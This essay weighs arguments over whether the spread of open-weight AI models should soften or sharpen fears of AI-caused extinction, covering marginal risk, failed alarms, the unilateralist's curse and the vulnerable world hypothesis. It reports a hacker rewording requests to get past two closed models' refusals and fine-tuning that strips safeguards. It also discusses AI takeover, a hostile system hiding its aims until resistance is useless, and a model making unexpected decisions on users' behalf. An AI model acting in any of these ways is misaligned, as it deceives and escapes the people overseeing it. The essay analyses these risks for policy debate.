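# Should existential-risk concerns about AI yield to the spread of open-weight models?

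## What are open-weight models, and what is the dispute about?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and change. By the end of 2026, the best of these models trailed the best commercial ones by only a few months. Some researchers, including employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems, have been warning that AI could cause human extinction. These warnings usually come with calls for someone to keep the technology under control, but nobody controls a file that strangers have already copied. Some people infer that the warnings are out of date, while others infer that the copying makes the danger worse.

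### Weights, and what a download allows

The models in question are mostly large language models, programs that take in text or images and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. The model converts its input into a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds these, layer after layer, using a fixed set of numbers called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights hold what the model has learned, such as French grammar or how to find a flaw in a web server. They also hold any learned tendency to refuse to help with a bomb, so a person who can change the weights can change that too.

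A file of weights contains only enormous tables of numbers, so a programmer cannot read it line by line like source code, as the Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026) explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The term "open-source AI" therefore overstates how open these models are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

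With a closed model, by contrast, the customer sends a request over the internet and the developer's machines compute the answer, so the weights stay with the developer. This lets the developer monitor requests and cut off access. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Governments can also intervene. In 2026, a single export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline for every customer, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*.

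Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, with no filter and no log that anyone else sees, in as many copies as their hardware can handle. They can study its inner workings as it runs. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples, which a law firm might do to teach it the firm's drafting style and a criminal might do to remove its refusals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay of August 2026, calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. The essay also notes that having the weights of a strong model lets people use it but doesn't enable them to build the next one, because that takes enormous computing power.

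### What it takes to run one

A model that is free to download may still be too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in early November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July, so what engineers learned about running K3 should largely apply to it.

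At four bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights come to 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips to reach a reasonable speed. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one fragment of text. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, since the choice of experts changes from one fragment to the next and all 896 must stay loaded.

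How many chips this takes depends on the use. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a program for running such models, lists eight NVIDIA B300 processors as one of the easiest set-ups. They make up a single large server, and the model barely fits on it. The minimum is sixteen with NVIDIA's B200 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips, and 快刀青衣 puts the price of a cluster of that size at about 17 million yuan, well over two million dollars, and its power draw at about 45 kilowatts.

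The 64-chip figure, however, is advice about efficiency, and treating it as a minimum overstates the barrier. The purchase price overstates it too, because chips can be rented. The cloud company Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 NVIDIA H100s at $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day. A typical teenager couldn't afford that, but a small company, a university group or a moderately successful criminal gang easily could, although the chips' owner could ask how they were being used. People who only want to use the model need no chips of their own, since any organisation can host the published model and sell access.

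K3 is also at the top of the size range. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. The small ones can run on far less powerful hardware.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish such models, nobody could download it there anymore. But existing copies would still work, and anyone who had one could post it elsewhere.

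The developer of an open-weight model also cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. When the developer of a closed model learns that some trick gets past its filters, it can update them for all its customers at once. Özcan and colleagues worry that people may discover that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release, when it is too late to withhold it.

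Licences do little to control how people use open-weight models. K3's licence attaches extra terms to some large commercial uses, which matters to firms concerned about legal liability. But Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work even though the licence expressly forbade it.

So a developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights, but not a decision to publish them. A government that banned open models after a first disaster would face the same problem, because the ban would bind future releases and reputable hosts but leave existing copies in place. An irreversible release need not do irreversible harm, though. Copies of models from 2023 are still in circulation and cause little concern, because their abilities now look modest. The risk depends mainly on how dangerous a model is while its abilities are still significant.

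### Misuse and loss of control

People who fear open-weight models may be worried about misuse or loss of control, and the debate tends to conflate the two. Misuse is when people deliberately use a model to cause harm, such as through the hacking, harassment and advice on making bombs or bioweapons that Astral Codex Ten mentions. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that pursue unintended goals and that their operators cannot stop. Moonshot lists a related but very mild problem, "excessive proactiveness", among K3's limitations, warning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The extreme case of loss of control is takeover, in which AI systems much more capable than people permanently end human control.

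Publishing a model's weights affects the risks of misuse and loss of control differently. A would-be attacker needs access to a model, which the developer can monitor and withdraw if the model is closed but not once its weights are published. Loss of control starts from the system itself, and it could happen inside the laboratory that trained the system before any outsider has a copy. Astral Codex Ten argues bluntly that hobbyists would not be spoiling a situation the big companies have under control, because nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the ends people intend.

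The dangers overlap. Someone may deliberately remove a model's restraints and then lose control of the result. Users can also weaken those restraints by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless.

A risk is existential if it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Most of what people fear from open models falls short of that. A wave of break-ins that costs billions, a hospital network down for a month or a poisoning campaign that kills dozens would be terrible, but societies recover from such things. Astral Codex Ten argues that criminal hacking also falls short, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed. The usual candidate for an existential outcome from misuse is an engineered pandemic, though most imaginable attacks of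 that kind would stop far short of extinction. The usual candidate from loss of control is an AI takeover.

A tyranny that could never be overthrown would also count as an existential risk, and fear of one can support arguments for or against open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about authoritarian governments having stronger models than America's. Newsroom America, quoting the MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest case for open models.

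Survivable harms also differ from an AI takeover in that they give warning, and Astral Codex Ten bases its case on this difference. If an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people, the essay predicts that governments will panic and impose bans well before anyone can wipe out a town. A hostile superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would have every reason to keep quiet until resistance was useless. If that is right, a good record on misuse is weak evidence about takeover, and a person can consistently tolerate open weights and fear extinction, which is roughly the essay's position.

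### Who the "doomers" are

In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, the journalist Ough (2026) describes "AI doomers" as people who argue that humanity faces a high risk of extinction from AI. The term is usually derogatory. In September 2026 the researcher Parker Thayer applied it to accounts that had spread a warning from a departing Anthropic employee, and suggested that these accounts and the AI companies had overlapping sources of funding. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op (for lack of a better term)". The suspicion is that fear of AI leads to regulation, which protects the leading companies.

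The definition covers a mixed group. Astral Codex Ten describes its own side as a loose band of AI safety advocates, effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), rationalists and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The definition arguably also fits some people who work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

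"Doomers" do not necessarily oppose open weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, no known AI safety organisation has made opposing them central to its work, and most are quietly neutral. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban, though it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights, and its chief scientist signed an appeal for the means to slow AI development.

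### The dispute in 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected partners. The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported on the day.
- 13 June: The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that OODA Loop's *What Happens When Chinese AI Is Better and Cheaper?* placed just behind the best closed ones. By 16 June the weights were on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026).
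- 24 July: An open letter that Microsoft organised, with 235 companies as signatories by early August, defended open weights against possible US restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later.
- 27 July: Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which it had unveiled earlier in the month.
- 28 July: In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
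- August: Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In late September Anthropic argued that this model poses a major cyberattack risk, because anyone can download and modify it.
- 7 September: Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action, and critics were calling the alarm a publicity operation.

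From this same run of events people draw opposite conclusions.

One side argues that fear of human extinction should no longer decide what people may build and publish, because there is no sign that such an extinction is coming. Anyone can now get capable models, and nobody can recall them. On this view, restraint by cautious people only leaves development to reckless ones and makes honest users less able to defend themselves.

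The other view is that within months of the leading laboratories learning to build something, strangers will be running it without safeguards, and no one will be able to recall it. On this view, the only reliable time for caution is before a dangerous capability exists, and every new release makes the warnings more urgent.

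## Why might wide availability be a reason to drop caution?

People make three arguments for dropping caution: that restriction is futile because the capability is already widely available, that earlier warnings proved false, and that many comparable models will limit the harm any one of them can do. These arguments are often conflated, but they depend on different facts, so a person can reject any of them and still accept the others.

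### Futility

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security analyst Tom Uren (2026) wrote that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "is an unwinnable battle". He argues that open-weight models already help with ordinary hacking and that nobody can reverse their spread. A restriction doesn't improve safety if attackers keep their tools, so he wants governments to worry less about safeguards and export bans and more about securing computer systems. He thinks they should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 running on their desk.

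Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and let the AI work out the rest. He used closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and told them he had permission to test his targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model.

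That is good evidence that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the hacker didn't use them and instead got past the safeguards on two closed models.

David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI in 2025, extends the argument to models that nobody has released yet. In a 2026 post reported by the trading platform Webull, he wrote that restrictions on open models "would do nothing to stop Chinese labs from shipping the next Kimi". Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta and one of the best-known AI researchers, told a United Nations audience in June 2026 that open platforms are "the direction of history". *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript in which LeCun compares closed AI to the proprietary servers of the 1990s, which cheap hardware and open-source software wiped out within a few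 years.

Uren is right that nobody can recall Kimi K3 now that its files have been copied. Sacks and LeCun go further and predict that somebody will publish its successors whatever governments do, which depends on the choices of a few companies and states. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) gives a reason to doubt LeCun's comparison with open-source software, which lives on contributed labour, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy that somebody has to pay for. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, suspects that Chinese industrial policy will keep funding this, which would support Sacks's prediction. But that would show only that American restrictions fail on their own. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks open models could become more dangerous than Mythos, told Fortune (2026) that any meaningful response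 needs an agreement with China. Such an agreement may be very hard to get, but that is a separate objection from Sacks's.

Restrictions can also be worth having even if they only delay access to a capability, because Uren's own remedy, better security across government and industry, will take years. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, calls it "a total blessing" that open models reach a given capability 6 to 18 months after the closed laboratories. Artzi similarly defends imperfect safeguards, comparing them to locking a pistol in a cabinet rather than leaving it on the table. But the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a campaign to keep models from bad actors could divert money and political attention from repairing the systems they attack.

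The argument that caution is futile once models are widely available is weakest against concerns about loss of control, because a system that nobody has trained yet is not available. Downloading a model does not give anyone the computing power to train a stronger one, so a small number of organisations still decide whether to build such a system, how to test it and whether to publish it. If the fear is that a new system will escape its makers' control inside the laboratory, the spread of older models is no reason for those makers to be less careful.

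### Marginal risk

The argument that the capability is already out can be put more carefully in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and public information already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. The paper responded to studies that, for example, found that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens but did not check whether a web search would do the same.

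Their procedure has six steps. They worked through it for two kinds of misuse, and got opposite results.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws they can exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
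| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders layer their protections, pay for bug reports and run the same search tools first | Platforms can take images down, but the software is widespread and runs on ordinary devices |
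| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded this way with an open model | Users can fine-tune a model on a particular person, and non-experts can then use it; real cases of harm exist |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could cope | Fairly easily: AI helps defenders too, and they have better access to their own systems | With difficulty, though authorities can pursue versions built for this purpose |
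| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones have strong safeguards |
| Added risk, early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong. A risk that nobody has properly measured may be small or large, and their paper does not justify assuming it is small.

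The low rating for software flaws also depends heavily on the sixth step, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports a test in which Anthropic had two of its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the later model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. If Opus 4.6 had been freely available for a year and no one had done any damage with it, that would have been reassuring about Opus 4.6 but almost no evidence about the safety of a model that routinely writes working attacks.

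The security company Aisle, however, reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). If so, Mythos was less far ahead of models anyone could already download than the Firefox figures suggest, at least on those examples. Either way, someone has to redo the assessment for each new level of capability.

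The case for release also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. In November 2019, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, it looked at how credible people found the output. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next size down, already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish. That was sensible enough for GPT-2, but if a developer always compares a new model with the previous release, differences that each look negligible can add up to a very large one.

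The US government took up marginal risk in July 2024, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the part of the Commerce Department that advises on communications policy. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Models with public weights pose more of it than similar models without them.
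- These large models pose more of it than smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add to what the published ones already make possible.

The last condition reflects the part of the futility argument that is right, which is that a rule about future releases cannot remove a capability people already have. But NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one that is equally unsafe.

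NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government leave open models alone for now, collect evidence, set thresholds for action and keep the option of restricting later releases. It also acknowledged that this approach might show a model is too dangerous to publish only after it has been published, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

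NTIA's partial answer was to watch closed models, since open ones were likely to match them within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". The plan requires a government that can test models and act before open ones catch up, and NTIA admitted that the United States could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. So the official body that applied marginal-risk reasoning most fully to open weights favored a fairly demanding form of caution.

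Neither document settles anything about extinction. NTIA's definition of a dual-use model covers models that can evade human control, but its detailed work on public safety concerns weapons and cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside as speculative in a footnote, and say their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

### The record of failed alarms

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He wants policymakers to ignore "science fiction" and not to restrict the technology over scenarios that have not materialised. Huang, like most people in this debate, has an interest in it, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Lambert makes the point about open weights specifically in Interconnects. He writes that people called them extremely dangerous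 around the time of GPT-2 in 2019 and again around GPT-4 in 2023, and "Both of these waves came and went."

One argument for dropping caution is that people predicted grave harm from open-weight models, companies released the models anyway, and the harm did not occur. On this view, the latest warnings deserve little weight.

GPT-2 is the usual example. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce disinformation. It released larger versions in May, August and November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that several outside researchers meanwhile reproduced the model in whole or in part, and that one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers had shown that extremists could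 fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but there was no sign that they were doing so.

The next two cases are less clear-cut. Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users easily bypassed its filter against sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues describe how pornography made with models derived from it spread quickly, including images that resembled real people without their consent. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers, somebody leaked them almost at once, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to express concern. The following year NTIA cited a case in which a later version, Llama 2, may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. The harm was real, and serious for the victims of the images, but nothing in this record comes close to a catastrophe.

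Many of the people who raised alarms about AI thought that disinformation would make text generators too dangerous to publish somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They were wrong, and this should count against them up to a point, because they may well be wrong again about where the threshold is.

But the uneventful release of GPT-2 does not refute OpenAI's case for caution, because OpenAI had not said that GPT-2 itself would be a disaster. In August 2019 it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Some researchers found this self-important. Lambert doesn't claim that the record settles the matter. He grants that the cyber risk from a model like Mythos is "far more tangible" than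 the earlier fears, and that publishing models above some level of hacking ability may be morally grey.

Sacks points to a different failed prediction. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in a post of 9 August 2025, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of its rivals and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, the leading models were performing at similar levels and overtaking one another. That was a fair description of mid-2025. It is evidence against the view of anyone who expected a runaway leader by then, but much weaker evidence against the views of those who expected one later or gave no date. It also doesn't address the fear of an AI takeover without a single leader, since several companies could each build a system they cannot control.

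### How much a quiet period proves

The argument from failed predictions is a claim about evidence, and a calculation with invented numbers helps show how strong it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a newly published model is dangerous, meaning that it will eventually enable some serious harm. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 70% chance of causing no visible harm in its first two months, because attackers need time to learn how to use it. A harmless model is certain to cause none.

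Two months pass and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is now

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.41.

The estimate has fallen from 50% to about 41%. This is a reason to be slightly less worried than before, but it is far from enough evidence to call the fears baseless.

A longer quiet period is stronger evidence, however. If the 70% chance applies afresh to every two months, a full quiet year brings the estimate down to about 11%. Someone who still says 50% after that year is ignoring evidence, which is the fair complaint behind Lambert's remark. But few models stay at the top for a year. Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro after little more than three months, so the reassuring record is for a model that people have already left for a stronger one. Some of the reassurance carries over to the newer model, but how much depends on how similar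 the two models' dangerous abilities are.

The result also depends on how visible the danger would be. If a hostile AI system hid its hostility until nobody could stop it, it might have a 98% chance of seeming harmless in any two months. In that case, two months without apparent harm would lower the estimate only from 50% to 49.5%, and a full year would lower it to about 47%.

If no quiet period, however long, can count against a fear, the people who warn of it must support it in other ways, such as with experiments on how AI systems behave or a convincing account of why control would fail. The 50% starting probability in the example is an assumption, and a reader who starts at 1% will still be at about 1% after the quiet year.

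### Many models as a check on one another

Unlike the other two arguments, the argument from balance treats wide availability as a protection. Sacks, who was then White House special adviser for AI and crypto according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), quoted the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan in the same August 2025 post. Because many groups had models of similar ability, Srinivasan expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than a single dominant system that destroys everyone.

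Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, makes a security case for open weights. It concedes that nobody controls weights after release, but argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. The argument assumes that rivals have roughly equal tools and that equal tools let them stop one another. If both assumptions hold, spreading the tools makes everyone safer.

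The argument that restrictions are futile and the argument that they deprive defenders of useful models make a stronger case together than either does alone. Restrictions must have some effect to deprive defenders of anything, but they may bind a hospital or a startup that obeys the law without stopping a criminal who uses a Chinese model. Such restrictions do some harm and little good. Sacks made roughly this complaint about limits on open models in 2026.

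The premise of rough equality is doubtful, though. Sacks based his optimism on five American companies competing at the frontier, and expected open models to offer 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. That competition could continue without any open weights. A defender who has only an open model is behind anyone with access to the best closed one, and Lambert expected in April 2026 that the best open models would soon fall further behind in general ability. This gap gives people who fear concentrated power a reason to want stronger open models, but it also means that open weights do not yet create that equality.

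Giving attackers and defenders the same tools also doesn't always produce a balance. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Defenders have advantages too, such as better access to their own systems, and AI may well help them more in the end. The offence-defence balance, meaning which side gains more from a capability both have, varies from one danger to another. People who run software can often repair it in days, but having the same AI model as an attacker doesn't make a person immune to an engineered virus.

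Loss of control is a further problem for Srinivasan's view, which has people in charge of every competing system. Factions that can direct their own AIs may restrain one another, but if nobody knows how to align such systems, having more of them creates more chances for one to go wrong. Different models might at least fail in different ways, and Kapoor and colleagues count that variety among the benefits of openness. But NTIA noted that if enough people build on the same open model, its faults will turn up everywhere at once.

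## Why might the spread of capable models raise the stakes?

A balance between rival models protects people only from harms that the cautious majority can prevent. If one holder can do the damage alone, everyone else's restraint won't prevent it, and this is the starting point for people who think open weights make AI more dangerous. A published model reaches many more people than a closed one, and their motives vary more. Its developer can't see what they do with it, and can't recall or fix the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

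### More holders, more chances

Suppose that n people hold a model and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of using it to cause a certain kind of disaster. Any one holder refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, five holders give a chance of about 5%, and a hundred give about 63%.

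Nobody knows p, the chance that any one holder of the model causes the disaster, but 1% is far too high for an ordinary user. The holder has to want the disaster, have whatever skill and materials the model can't supply, and avoid arrest long enough to carry it out. If a million people download a model and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is just under 10%. With thirty determined people who each have a 1% chance, it is about 26%.

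A lot depends on how many people want to cause mass harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", thinks there are very few. In the comments under a critical forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...* (2025), he wrote that he would worry much more if shown, say, ten groups that would love to build a "super virus" and lacked only the know-how that a language model could provide. Even ten might be enough. If the model gave each group an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

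The formula also assumes that holders are independent, which they aren't. Their attacks may all fail for the same reason, for instance because one software update blocks them. In the extreme case, where either all hundred holders do harm or none does, the chance of any harm falls from 63% back to 1%. But that 1% is now a chance of a hundred disasters at once, so the lower probability does little to reassure someone whose main fear is a catastrophe too big to recover from. The shared flaws that NTIA pointed to could produce something like this, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn of "correlated and cascading failures".

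The warning is notable because Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, itself publishes the open-weight GLM models. The two organisations also concede in the framework that only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, since that person can share the altered version with everyone else.

According to the framework, however, the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These requirements do lower n, but perhaps not by much or for long, since people can rent the hardware and one renter can host an altered copy for many others.

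The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, which should lower p, although monitoring did not stop the hacker in Addis Ababa. The developer can also act after a near miss, whereas the exposure from open weights continues. A risk of 1% a year that nobody can switch off adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, unless defences improve.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The same formula applies to developers deciding whether to publish, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take some step alone, and who each want to take it only if it would benefit the world. Each estimates the benefit with some error. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one person mistakenly judges it beneficial. In the formula, p is now the probability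 that any one developer makes this honest mistake.

In their example the true value of the step is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a benefit. The chance that somebody takes the step is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five. Whether it is taken depends on the highest estimate, even though the group's average may be quite accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates the goods wins and overpays.

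Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is more serious when nobody can undo the step. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released one or two dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits bred and became the country's most hated pest.

The reverse problem does not arise when publishing is a good step, because if one developer is too timid, another will probably publish. This model of developers' choices is also a simplification. AI developers read many of the same test results, so their errors are not independent, which makes it less likely that one will publish when the others would not. But they also have commercial and political reasons to publish, which may raise all their estimates of how beneficial publishing would be.

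Sacks argues that restriction is futile because somebody will publish no matter what America does. Bostrom and colleagues, who describe the unilateralist's curse, would see the same fact as a fault in how the decision gets made. They propose that people who can each act alone should do so less readily. In a version of their model with four people, each should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or the group can decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they halted research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules.

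National laws don't necessarily solve the problem, because the most optimistic country may then decide for everyone. An American limit that doesn't bind Moonshot has this weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, nevertheless think that researchers should disregard whether somebody else will publish soon and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for drafting a common rule, but it is harder to follow for a company that expects its rivals to ignore the rule.

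*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, makes the usual objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss one such dissenter, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. But they say that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. The size of the worst case also matters, because a society can tolerate many mistaken leaks to get one like Ellsberg's, but not many mistaken releases of something that could kill millions.

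### A vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether technology could ever reach that point. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to suppress the secret, but students would work it out, and nobody could remove the materials from circulation. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

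Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation could fall far short of extinction, since Bostrom defines it as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

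A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

He also explains why it might not help much that few people want mass harm. Halving the number of such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, he estimates. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, so nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If that number could lie anywhere across about four orders of magnitude, with each equally likely, halving the number of attackers would change the outcome over less than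 a tenth of that range. But the estimate depends on that assumption. If a catastrophe needed a large conspiracy of skilled people, the scarcity of willing participants would be real protection.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. An AI model also differs from the easy bomb in that it can supply instructions but not a laboratory or materials, so its danger depends on whether knowledge is what attackers lack.

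His general remedy is unattractive because states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop individuals who can't be deterred. He imagines compulsory cameras worn around the neck, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. The example should worry anyone who hopes for both open weights and privacy, because if he is right, the more widely a catastrophic capability spreads, the more people states will have to watch.

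### What "AI 2027" left out

"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and leads by 2030 to either utopia or human extinction, depending largely on how carefully the leading American developer behaves. Andrew Dickson objects in a forum post that the scenario mentions open-source AI only once, in passing, and never mentions open models. He calls open-source software a public good and doesn't support regulating open AI today, but he thinks a forecast that leaves out open models is not credible.

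In the scenario, a model from February 2028 can plan the release of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson points out that if open models are a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029, yet in the story this has no consequences. He adds that slowing down the leading companies could make this worse. They would have more time to make their own systems safe, but the superintelligent AI that is supposed to police everyone else would arrive later.

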